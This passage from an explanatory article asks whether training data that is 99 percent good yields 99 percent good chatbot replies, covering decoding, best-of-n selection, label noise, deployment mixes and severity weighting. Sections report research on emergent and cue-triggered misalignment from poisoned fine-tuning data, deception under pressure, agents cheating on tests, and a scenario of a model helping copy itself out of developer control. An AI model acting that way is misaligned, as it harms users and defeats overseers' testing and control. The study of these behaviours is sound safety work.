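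The first condition is demanding. Let k be the model's excess loss, meaning how far its average loss per reply is above the lowest possible value for the data. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gap between the two good shares:

gap ≤ √(k/2)

To guarantee a gap of at most 1 percentage point, the excess loss k must be at most 0.0002, or one millionth per token for a 200-token reply. The actual gap is often smaller than the inequality allows. For example, if the data give a good answer 99 percent of the time and the model does so 90 percent of the time, k is about 0.071. The inequality then allows a gap of up to 19 points, but the actual gap is 9.

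Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a similar result for a model that learns from several teachers, each equally likely to answer any given question. If the model matches their combined answers exactly and samples from them unchanged, its average score is the average of the teachers' scores, so it can't do better than the best teacher.

### Taking the likeliest reply

How the operator chooses replies can greatly affect the percentage of good answers, even when the data and the model stay the same. If a single token decides between a good and a bad answer, a temperature of T raises the odds of the good answer to the power 1/T. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 2, so the answer is good only 91 percent of the time. Lower temperatures favour whichever answer is already more common. If the operator always takes the likeliest answer, a model with a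 54 percent chance of a good answer gives a good one every time, while a model with a 46 percent chance never does.

Suppose a dataset contains 99 good replies to a prompt for every bad one. Always choosing the most likely reply removes the bad ones if enough of the good replies share the same wording. But if the good replies come in 200 equally common wordings and the bad reply is always worded the same way, each good wording has a probability of 0.495 percent and the bad reply has 1 percent, so the most likely complete reply is the bad one. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it can avoid the bad reply if the good replies begin in the same way.

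Zhang and colleagues show that a model can outperform its teachers when sampled at a low temperature. In the simplest case, a single teacher gives the best answer most of the time and a random one otherwise. The random answers are spread over all the options, so the best answer is still the most common. A low enough temperature then removes most of the mistakes.

They tested the idea on chess by training small models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The models played better than the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1,000-rated players' model's estimated chance of winning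 by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

A model trained on chess games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a stronger player in this way. They found that moves in the same position varied less in the data from stronger players. If most of the players make the same mistake in a position, a model that always picks the most likely move will repeat it.

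### Taking the highest-scoring reply

An operator can also sample several replies and show the one that a scoring program rates highest. If the program always rates good replies above bad ones, the user sees a bad reply only when every sample is bad. With 16 samples and a 1 percent bad rate, this almost never happens. If the program rates bad replies higher, perhaps because they sound more confident, the user sees a bad reply whenever at least one sample is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent.

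| Replies sampled | Bad replies shown if the scorer prefers them | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 64% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 100% |

The limit in the last column holds for any scorer. A bad reply can be chosen only if at least one of the n samples is bad, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single sample is bad. Choosing the best of 16 can therefore multiply the rate of bad replies by at most 16.

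Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a limit of this kind for a method called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. In general,

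expected cost ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With 1 percent bad replies and a scorer that prefers them, the bad rate reaches this limit. The top 10 percent of replies would be 10 percent bad, and the top 1 percent would be entirely bad.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* describes plain imitation as the case where q is 1. At the other extreme, always choosing the highest-scoring action has no limit on its expected harm, because that action may hide an arbitrarily large harm. Quantilization's limit on expected harm assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. If they can be hugely beneficial as well as hugely harmful, the two may cancel out in the base distribution, and selecting by score could pick only the harmful actions. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilization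 depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The limit is also of little use for reinforcement learning, where repeated selection can turn a rare cheat into the usual reply.

### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

The invented dataset has 46 bad replies among its 100 medication conversations. We can distribute them in two ways without changing any of the dataset's percentages. In one, the bad replies are scattered, so a reply has a 46 percent chance of being bad whatever the customer asks. In the other, 46 of the conversations are about children's doses, and those are the ones with bad replies.

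| Where the bad replies are | Good medication replies, one sampled at a temperature of 1 | Good medication replies, always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 54% | 100% |
| All about children's doses | 54% | 54% |

Choosing the most likely reply removes the scattered errors because most replies are good. It can't help with children's doses, where the model has seen only bad replies and would give a bad one every time. If the errors in the other two slices were scattered, choosing the most likely reply would make this second model 99.54 percent good overall, which is better than its training data.

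Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The models gave some misaligned answers to questions about fishing and the sea, but none to the ordinary versions of the same questions.

The 100 percent in the table also depends on how broadly the model generalises. A majority of 54 to 46 is reliable only if the model treats all questions about medication as one group. If it treated them as ten topics with ten conversations each, chance would give about 27 percent of topics more bad replies than good and leave another 25 percent tied. Scattered errors do less harm when they differ from one another, because the good answer can then be the most common even if most replies are bad.

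### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can test this by deliberately corrupting some of the labels in a training set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) did this with Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as which department should handle it. Laya always picks the option it scores as most likely. When trained on 2,818 correctly labelled examples, it was right on 86.9 percent of 1,065 test messages from the same source as the training data.

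Replacing 10 percent of the labels with random wrong ones made no detectable difference. Replacing 20 percent lowered performance by 3.4 percentage points and replacing 40 percent lowered it by 8.7, far less than if the model had copied the errors in proportion. But the drop with 20 percent wrong labels grew to 7.4 points when each mislabelled option was always replaced with the wrong option the model was most likely to confuse it with.

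In both versions, the right option still has about 80 percent of the labels, so a perfect learner would lose no accuracy. But Laya had few examples of each option. On a question with twelve options, random errors give each wrong option only about 2 percent of the labels, while concentrated errors give one wrong option 20 percent, and a model with imperfect estimates can more easily mistake that option for the right one. Khan and Misri ran each test only once and used the test messages to find the confusing options, which may exaggerate the difference.

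Laya's average confidence also fell below its accuracy in every run with wrong labels. We would expect this from a model whose probabilities reflect the errors in the data but whose most likely answer is usually still right. Part of the drop may have come from the training program, which used some of the wrong labels to adjust the model's confidence.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar tests on three language models. In one task, the models judged whether a review was positive or negative, and the researchers reversed some of the training labels.

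| Labels reversed | Correct labels | GPT-2, correct answers | Qwen2, correct answers | Llama-2, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

With 20 percent of the labels reversed, all three models were more accurate than their labels. Accuracy had to drop steeply at some point, because when there are two options and half the labels are reversed, the labels carry no information. At 40 percent, Qwen2 was already less accurate than its labels.

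The researchers also replaced some reference translations with unrelated sentences, which creates errors that have little in common. Replacing 40 percent of them lowered Llama-2's score on a standard translation measure only from 52.0 to 50.4. But the lack of similarity between errors isn't the whole explanation, because replacing 40 percent of the answers in a reading test with randomly chosen ones lowered Qwen2's score from 68.0 to 49.7. Llama-2 scored lower on that test with 30 percent wrong answers than with 40 percent, so some of the differences are probably variation between training runs.

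Real errors are usually less random than these. The same paper cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the example's content.

### Mixing good and bad advice

Experiments with corrupted labels mainly test whether a model gets the right answer. To test how bad examples affect a chatbot's advice, Ouyang and colleagues ran 35 fine-tuning jobs on GPT-4o with their mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. They tested the models at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of answers that the AI judge rated poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong examples. Each percentage is based on about 100 answers.

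| Bad training examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When half of the fine-tuning examples were bad, only 8 to 10 percent of the answers were bad. The temperature can't fully explain this. If the models had learned only from these examples, taking the likeliest answer should have made nearly all the answers bad when 75 percent of the examples were bad, yet around half of the answers were acceptable or better. GPT-4o's earlier training probably still had a strong influence, as if the 6,000 examples had been added to a much larger set of good ones. The percentage of good examples in the fine-tuning set doesn't account for this earlier training.

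The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of bad data. Its abstract says 10 to 25 percent of incorrect data dramatically harms performance in the field but not moral alignment. The results section describes the effect on both as insignificant, and the discussion says dangerous and misaligned answers rose tenfold. The paper's figures for obvious errors support the results section, but its tables contain mistakes. Several list 0 percent of answers as aligned even though the judge rated nearly all of them good or excellent, and the moral alignment figures for health are identical to those for finance.

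In a similar experiment at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. To test for emergent misalignment, they asked 44 questions, mostly unrelated to the training examples, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it took 75 percent. The effect of a given share of bad examples can therefore depend on what the examples are. The researchers think code led to less misalignment partly because of how they generated it, and partly because the models trained on it often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned.

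They also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity they call the "toxic persona" feature, which is strongest in text by morally questionable characters. The feature was substantially more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared as that share rose, so the feature could serve as an early warning. The researchers caution that 25 percent is "not a lower bound", because earlier poisoning attacks succeeded with much smaller shares.

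By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found no morally bad answers in finance or law when half or fewer of the examples were bad. Sampling temperature may be part of the reason. If a misaligned answer has a probability of 3 percent, it will eventually appear in random samples, but a model that always picks the most likely token may never give it.

The order of the examples can matter more than their share. In another test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, even though only about 2 percent of the examples across the two stages were good. Models repaired this way may still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad data.

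Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence on this behaviour and retrained the model with some of the examples removed. Removing a random 20 percent made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20 percent lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent.

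Training on 5 percent of the examples, about 300, had roughly as much effect as training on them all. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 20 to 60 percent depending on which 5 percent the researchers chose. All of these training sets were 100 percent bad, so a count of bad examples couldn't have predicted the difference. A list of the worst examples for one model wouldn't necessarily apply to others either, because Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples varied between model families and sizes.

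### Tests near 1 percent

Most of these experiments used at least 5 percent bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, went down to 1 percent by adding bad medical advice to an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They then measured honesty under pressure by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. The honesty score fell by 25 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

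The 25 percent drop from 1 percent bad data is weaker evidence against the proportional claim than it appears, because the experiment doesn't meet the claim's conditions. The training data consisted of ordinary requests and medical questions, while the test put models in situations where lying would be useful. The results are also erratic. On a separate test of deception, Llama-3.1-8B deceived less often after training with 5 percent bad data (21.1 percent of the time) than with none (25.7 percent). Hu and colleagues saw a clear increase for this model only at 30 percent bad data.

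Khalifa and colleagues may have run the closest thing to a direct test. They fine-tuned models on puzzle solutions, about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. The models almost never cheated before reinforcement learning, so their cheating rate could have been 1.2 percent or close to zero.

No published experiment seems to have tested the claim under all four conditions with about 1 percent bad examples. A researcher could test it by fine-tuning a model on a dataset like the invented one, then asking it new questions from the same three slices in the same proportions. The judge who labelled the data would mark one reply to each question, sampled at a temperature of 1. If the claim is right, about 99 percent of all replies and 54 percent of those about medication would be good. Repeating the test with the model's most likely reply to each question would show which errors were scattered and which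 the model had learned as its usual answer.

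## What happens when real use differs from the training mix?

Users may send a chatbot a higher proportion of coding questions than its training data contained, or ask about subjects the data never covered. The percentage of bad replies can then rise or fall severalfold, even though the model has not changed.

Three mixes can differ here. The training mix is the proportions of the slices in the training data, the test mix is their proportions in the questions a developer uses to measure the model, and the deployment mix is their proportions in real use. With any of the three, the overall rate is a weighted average:

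overall bad rate = m₁b₁ + m₂b₂ + … + mₖbₖ

Here mᵢ is slice i's share of the mix, and bᵢ is the percentage of the model's replies in that slice that are bad.

A model that matched the invented dataset's rate of bad replies in each slice would give bad replies to 0.2 percent of everyday questions, 4 percent of coding questions and 46 percent of medication questions. If 60 percent of its users' questions were everyday questions, 35 percent were about coding and 5 percent were about medication, 3.82 percent of its replies would be bad (0.60 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 46).

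| Mix | Everyday | Coding | Medication | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | 90% | 9% | 1% | 99% |
| More coding and medication | 60% | 35% | 5% | 96.2% |
| Almost all everyday questions | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| A pharmacy's advice line | 10% | 0% | 90% | 58.6% |

The second mix produces almost four times as many bad replies as the training mix, and the third produces just over a quarter as many. For any mix of these three slices, the total must fall between the worst slice's 54 percent good and the best slice's 99.8 percent. The medication share affects the total most. Moving one percentage point of use from everyday questions to medication adds 0.46 points to the bad rate, while moving it to coding adds 0.04.

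### A better model with a worse score

Because the overall score depends on the mix, a model can score higher than another on every slice and still score lower overall if the two are tested on different mixes. This example has only two slices.

| | Bad, everyday questions | Bad, coding | Bad overall, 95/5 mix | Bad overall, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 4% | 0.39% | 2.10% |
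| Model B | 0.1% | 3% | 0.25% | 1.55% |

If A's developer tests it on 95 percent everyday questions and 5 percent coding, and B's developer tests it on equal numbers of each, the published figures will be 0.39 and 1.55 percent. B appears about four times worse, although it does better than A in both slices. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears when both developers use the same mix, because a model that is better in every slice is better on any shared mix.

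A shared test can't establish which model is better overall when each is better at a different kind of question. For example, a model C might give bad replies to 0.1 percent of everyday questions but 6 percent of coding questions. C has a lower overall bad rate than A if coding makes up less than about 4.8 percent of use, and a higher one if it makes up more. We therefore can't say which model is better without specifying what it will be used for.

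### Reweighting the data

Developers often know roughly what their users ask but have labelled data with a different mix. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each item a weight equal to

share of its slice in deployment / share of its slice in the data

With the invented dataset and the 60/35/5 mix, the correction works like this:

| Slice | Weight | Bad conversations | Bad conversations after weighting |
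|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60/90 = 0.67 | 18 | 12 |
| Coding | 35/9 = 3.89 | 36 | 140 |
| Medication | 5/1 = 5 | 46 | 230 |
| All | | 100 | 382 |

The weighted total is still 10,000 conversations, so 3.82 percent are bad, which matches the slice formula. The same method works on test results, so a developer can estimate the bad rate for a new product without writing a new test. The estimate depends heavily on the slices with large weights, so one mislabelled medication reply changes it 7.5 times as much as one mislabelled everyday reply.

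A developer can also apply the weights to the loss during training. Like sampling a slice more often, this doesn't change the percentage of good replies within each slice.

Importance weighting assumes that each slice has the same mix of questions in use as in the data. If the 46 bad medication replies are the only ones about children's doses, and children's doses make up 80 percent of the medication questions that users send, a model that copies the data will get 80 percent of users' medication questions wrong. Giving the whole slice a larger weight can't correct for that. The developer would have to notice that children's doses need their own slice and split them off.

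The method fails completely for a slice that is missing from the data. If 2 percent of users' questions are about the law but the dataset has no legal questions, the weight for legal questions is 2 divided by 0, which is undefined. The percentage of the dataset's legal replies that are good is also undefined, so the proportional claim is ill-posed for this slice because there is no percentage for the model to match.

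The model will still answer legal questions, and a test could measure how often it answers them badly. Without a test, the developer can only work out a range for the overall bad rate, from 3.7 percent if every legal answer is good to 5.7 percent if every one is bad. If legal questions were 30 percent of use, the range would be 30 points wide.

In practice we can often guess better than that, because some missing subjects are close to ones in the data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural network researcher, illustrates this with a program that learns to recognise forks. If it trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar ones. A six-tined fork is outside that range, and the program is quite likely to get it wrong. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from an unfamiliar angle, is even further from the data.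 The post suggests training chatbots on a few examples from far outside normal use, such as a user who argues that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control. It offers no experiments, and its author is unsure how much this would help.

### Bad behaviour that depends on the prompt

So far a person has drawn the boundaries between slices, but a model may divide its training data differently. Dubiński and colleagues show how much this can mislead a developer. They study conditional misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad part of the training data. In their standard test, a model answers each of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times at a temperature of 1.

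In their main experiment on mixing, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They varied the share of insecure code and trained at least three models for each mixture. They then asked the eight questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, meaning a piece of text inside a line of code.

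| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. A developer who asked only the plain questions would conclude that training data that was 20 percent bad, or even 90 percent bad, had almost no effect on GPT-4o. With the template, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on data with only 5 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as a Python string.

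This partly fits the view that concentrated errors survive training because good examples elsewhere don't contradict them. All the code in the mixture was insecure, and adding friendly conversations didn't change that. But a model that merely copied each part of the mixture would write insecure code for programmers and behave well otherwise. These models gave misaligned answers to questions about boredom or marriage because the answer had to look like code.

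The effect was also far from proportional to the share of insecure code. Raising that share from 20 to 90 percent increased GPT-4o's rate with the template by less than 3 percentage points. For some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this and found the same pattern.

The slice formula can turn these results into a rough forecast. If 1 percent of a product's prompts resembled the code template, a rate of 22.3 percent on those prompts and 0.4 percent on the rest would give an overall rate of about 0.6 percent. In a programming tool where half of the prompts resembled the template, the overall rate would be about 11 percent. Real rates would probably be lower, because the eight questions give a model unusual room to misbehave and programmers mostly ask for code.

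Other prompts connected to code also raised the rate, though one of them, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, had a more moderate effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern when the bad examples were insecure code and when they were poor computer security advice. For the security advice, a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner brought out the bad behaviour.

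#### Poisonous fish recipes

Insecure code and friendly conversation look nothing alike, which may be why the models kept them apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the good and bad examples had the same form. GPT-4.1 produced names for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Each fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves in a dish of baked cod, and the other recipes were safe. The researchers trained models on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

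To test the models, the researchers wrote a version of each of the eight questions related to fish or the sea. After training on 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent of requests for ways to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent of questions about guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions, and did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness.

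The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions with any mixture. But according to the appendix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous, and it gave more as that share rose. Depending on the model, a small share of bad data may affect answers only when its cue is present, or it may affect answers to ordinary questions too.

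#### Attempts to remove it

Adding good data afterwards reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. After training GPT-4o models only on insecure code, the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 good conversations. With the code template, the models then gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without the template. Only two of the eight questions still produced misaligned answers.

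Changing the requests in the training data left a similar gap. Earlier experiments had found that training on insecure code caused no broad bad behaviour if the user in the data asked for it openly, for instance to teach a security class. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4.1 models trained on such data and asked them questions that also mentioned preparing class materials. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so when asked the plain questions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

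Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, can create cues for that behaviour that testers are unlikely to think of. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In the experiment with facts about Hitler, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make a model claim to be him. The results varied greatly between training runs and with the wording of the inoculation prompt.

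Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 21.6 percent of the time if the test repeated that instruction. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, and two similar instructions no longer had any effect. In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 percent to 3.1 percent. Most of that reduction might not come from the reasoning itself, because training on answers from the same reasoning model with the reasoning deleted lowered the rate to 6.3 percent.

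These are small fine-tuning experiments, and commercial models go through much more varied training. A 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic was closer to real practice and had a similar result. After safety training on chat-style prompts, a model that had learned to cheat behaved well in chat-style tests. But up to 70 percent of its earlier misalignment remained on some tests where it worked as an agent.

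The proportional claim is hard to apply because a developer can't weight a slice without knowing that it exists. Someone who had read the recipes could guess that fish mattered, but a developer with a million assorted conversations probably couldn't guess which formatting instruction, subject or turn of phrase marked the bad ones. A test that lacked the cue would measure a rate of bad behaviour near zero.

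### Finding out what users ask

Software reliability engineers faced a simpler form of this problem long before chatbots. A program can pass nearly all its tests and still fail often for customers, because they rely on features the testers neglected. The engineers address this with an operational profile, which lists what users do with a program and the probability of each action.

To build an operational profile, software testers identify the groups of people who use the program, list what each group does with it, and estimate how often, usually from records of an earlier version. They then choose test cases at random in those proportions. If 1 percent of the tests fail, roughly 1 percent of operations should fail in use, as long as the profile is accurate. The 99 percent success rate therefore applies to a specific mix of uses, which the proportional claim doesn't give for the model's behaviour.

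A test sampled at random from a usage profile will usually include few, if any, examples of rare kinds of use. If medication questions are 0.1 percent of use, a test of 1,000 questions will contain one on average. Testers can add more questions of a rare kind, especially where a failure could do serious harm, and then use importance weighting so that the overall score reflects the mix in real use.

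A chatbot's profile is harder to write than an ordinary program's. A cash machine has a short menu, so its operations are easy to count. Chatbot users type whatever they like, so somebody has to sort their messages into slices before counting them. The sorting can miss important differences. A developer who sorted messages by subject would file a question about marriage under relationships, even if it asked for the reply as a Python string.

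Products also need separate profiles. OpenAI reported that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. The share is probably much higher for a service that offers emotional support, and lower for a coding assistant.

Even an accurate profile goes out of date, partly because people change what they ask as models improve. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in which agents attempt paid freelance projects. In about a year, the share of projects that the best agents completed acceptably rose from 2.5 percent to around a fifth. Few customers would give such work to an agent that succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, but many more might try it once the rate reaches a fifth. Their new requests would include many hard tasks that the old profile hardly covered.

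An improvement can therefore make the overall figure worse. Suppose an update to the model trained on the invented dataset halves its bad rate on coding, from 4 to 2 percent, and leaves its other rates unchanged. Programmers notice and use the model more, so coding rises from 9 to 35 percent of use while everyday questions fall from 90 to 64 percent. The overall bad rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. This is the same reversal as with models A and B, except that the two scores belong to one product before and after an update. A developer who tracked only the total might withdraw the update even though it made no slice worse.

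### Cheating rates on a chosen test mix

Published rates of bad behaviour usually come from a test mix that researchers chose, which may not resemble real use. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan released figures for how often AI agents cheat, such as by passing a check without doing the task it was meant to verify. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1 percent. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

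A user can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on their next task. If the 25 scenarios count equally, an agent that cheated in 20 percent of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the headline rate, while other customers might see none.

The Center for AI Safety's benchmark, described in *CheatBench* (2026), covers ten categories of work, including mathematical research, coding and visual tasks. IT Brew gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate on it as 11 percent, compared with 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's scenarios. Both rates can be correct because the two tests contain different tasks. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next lowest was 39 percent, but four OpenAI models did better than it on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may not have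 covered the same OpenAI models.

CheatBench's overall rate weights its ten categories equally, even if people use agents more for some than for others. The categories also don't all measure the same thing. In software engineering, a task counts as cheating if any recorded attempt at it cheats, while sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) has a continuous score instead of a count. So the 11 percent isn't a percentage of tasks, attempts or any other single unit. *CheatBench* also cautions that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

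*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, which suggests that cheating isn't limited to tests designed to provoke it. But capability evaluations contain many difficult tasks, where models have more reason to take shortcuts than in routine work, so they can't provide a cheating rate for ordinary use either.

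To estimate from a test how often an agent will cheat in real use, we also need to know at least how often real tasks offer a chance to cheat. Consider an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day and takes 4.1 percent of its chances. If 2 percent of the tasks offer one, it will cheat a little less than once a day on average. If half of them do, it will cheat about 20 times a day. An agent that takes only 0.8 percent of its chances would cheat about once a week in the first case and four times a day in the second. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet such chances many times a day.

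The operator's instructions can also change the rate. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A company that adds this line to every prompt may therefore see less cheating than it would expect from a benchmark without the line, even if the tasks are the same.

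## How do stakes change the percentage?

In the percentages so far, a reply that gets a film's release date wrong and a reply that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug each count as one failure. To include the consequences, we need to give each failure a severity, a number for how much harm it does.

Suppose a bad answer does, on average, 1 unit of harm in everyday questions, 20 in coding and 1,000 in medication. These severities, like the dataset, are invented. The harm varies around each average. For example, some wrong answers about medication do no harm and a few could kill someone.

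### Expected harm and the stakes-weighted share

Expected harm is frequency times failure rate times severity, added up over the slices:

expected harm per reply = m₁b₁s₁ + m₂b₂s₂ + … + mₖbₖsₖ

This is the formula for the overall bad rate with one more factor, sᵢ, the severity of a bad reply in slice i. For a model that matches the invented dataset, 10,000 replies in the training mix give these totals:

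| Slice | Bad replies | Severity | Harm | Harm if every reply were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 18 | 1 | 18 | 9,000 |
| Coding | 36 | 20 | 720 | 18,000 |
| Medication | 46 | 1,000 | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 100 | | 46,738 | 127,000 |

The expected harm is 46,738 / 10,000, or about 4.7 units per reply. Medication makes up 1 percent of the conversations, 46 percent of the bad replies and 98 percent of the harm.

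The stakes-weighted share is the percentage good when each reply counts in proportion to the harm a bad answer could do in its place. For this dataset it is 100 × (1 − 46,738 / 127,000), or 63.2 percent, compared with 99 percent when every example counts equally.

Both measures use the same severities, but they can move very differently when the deployment mix changes.

| Mix (everyday/coding/medication) | Good replies | Good by stakes | Expected harm per reply |
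|---|---|---|---|
| 90/9/1, the training data | 99% | 63.2% | 4.7 |
| 60/35/5 | 96.2% | 59.6% | 23.3 |
| 99/0.9/0.1 | 99.7% | 78.4% | 0.5 |
| 10/0/90, the pharmacy | 58.6% | 54.0% | 414 |

Moving from the training mix to the 60/35/5 mix multiplies the bad replies by 3.8 and the harm by about 5, yet the stakes-weighted share falls by less than 4 points. This is because extra medication questions increase both the harm the model does and the harm it could have done, and the share depends on the ratio of the two. The share is therefore useful for judging how well a model performs where mistakes are serious. Expected harm per reply is the better guide to how much damage a product will do, and multiplying it by the number of replies gives the total.

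To calculate expected harm, a judge only has to rate the severity of the failures. For the stakes-weighted share, the judge also has to give every good reply a severity by guessing how much harm a bad reply would have done in its place.

### Fewer failures, more harm

A model that fails 100 times on everyday questions does 100 units of harm. A model that fails 10 times on medication questions does 10,000 units, which is 100 times the harm from a tenth of the failures. For the same number of failures, the harm can differ by a factor of 1,000 depending on which questions the model fails on. Each row below describes 10,000 replies in the training mix, 100 of them bad.

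| Where the 100 bad replies fall | Good replies | Harm | Good by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in everyday questions | 99% | 100 | 99.9% |
| At random (average result) | 99% | 1,270 | 99% |
| As in the invented dataset | 99% | 46,738 | 63.2% |
| All in medication | 99% | 100,000 | 21.3% |

The two percentages agree when failures are unrelated to stakes. The invented dataset scores much lower when weighted by stakes because its failures are concentrated in the slice where they matter most.

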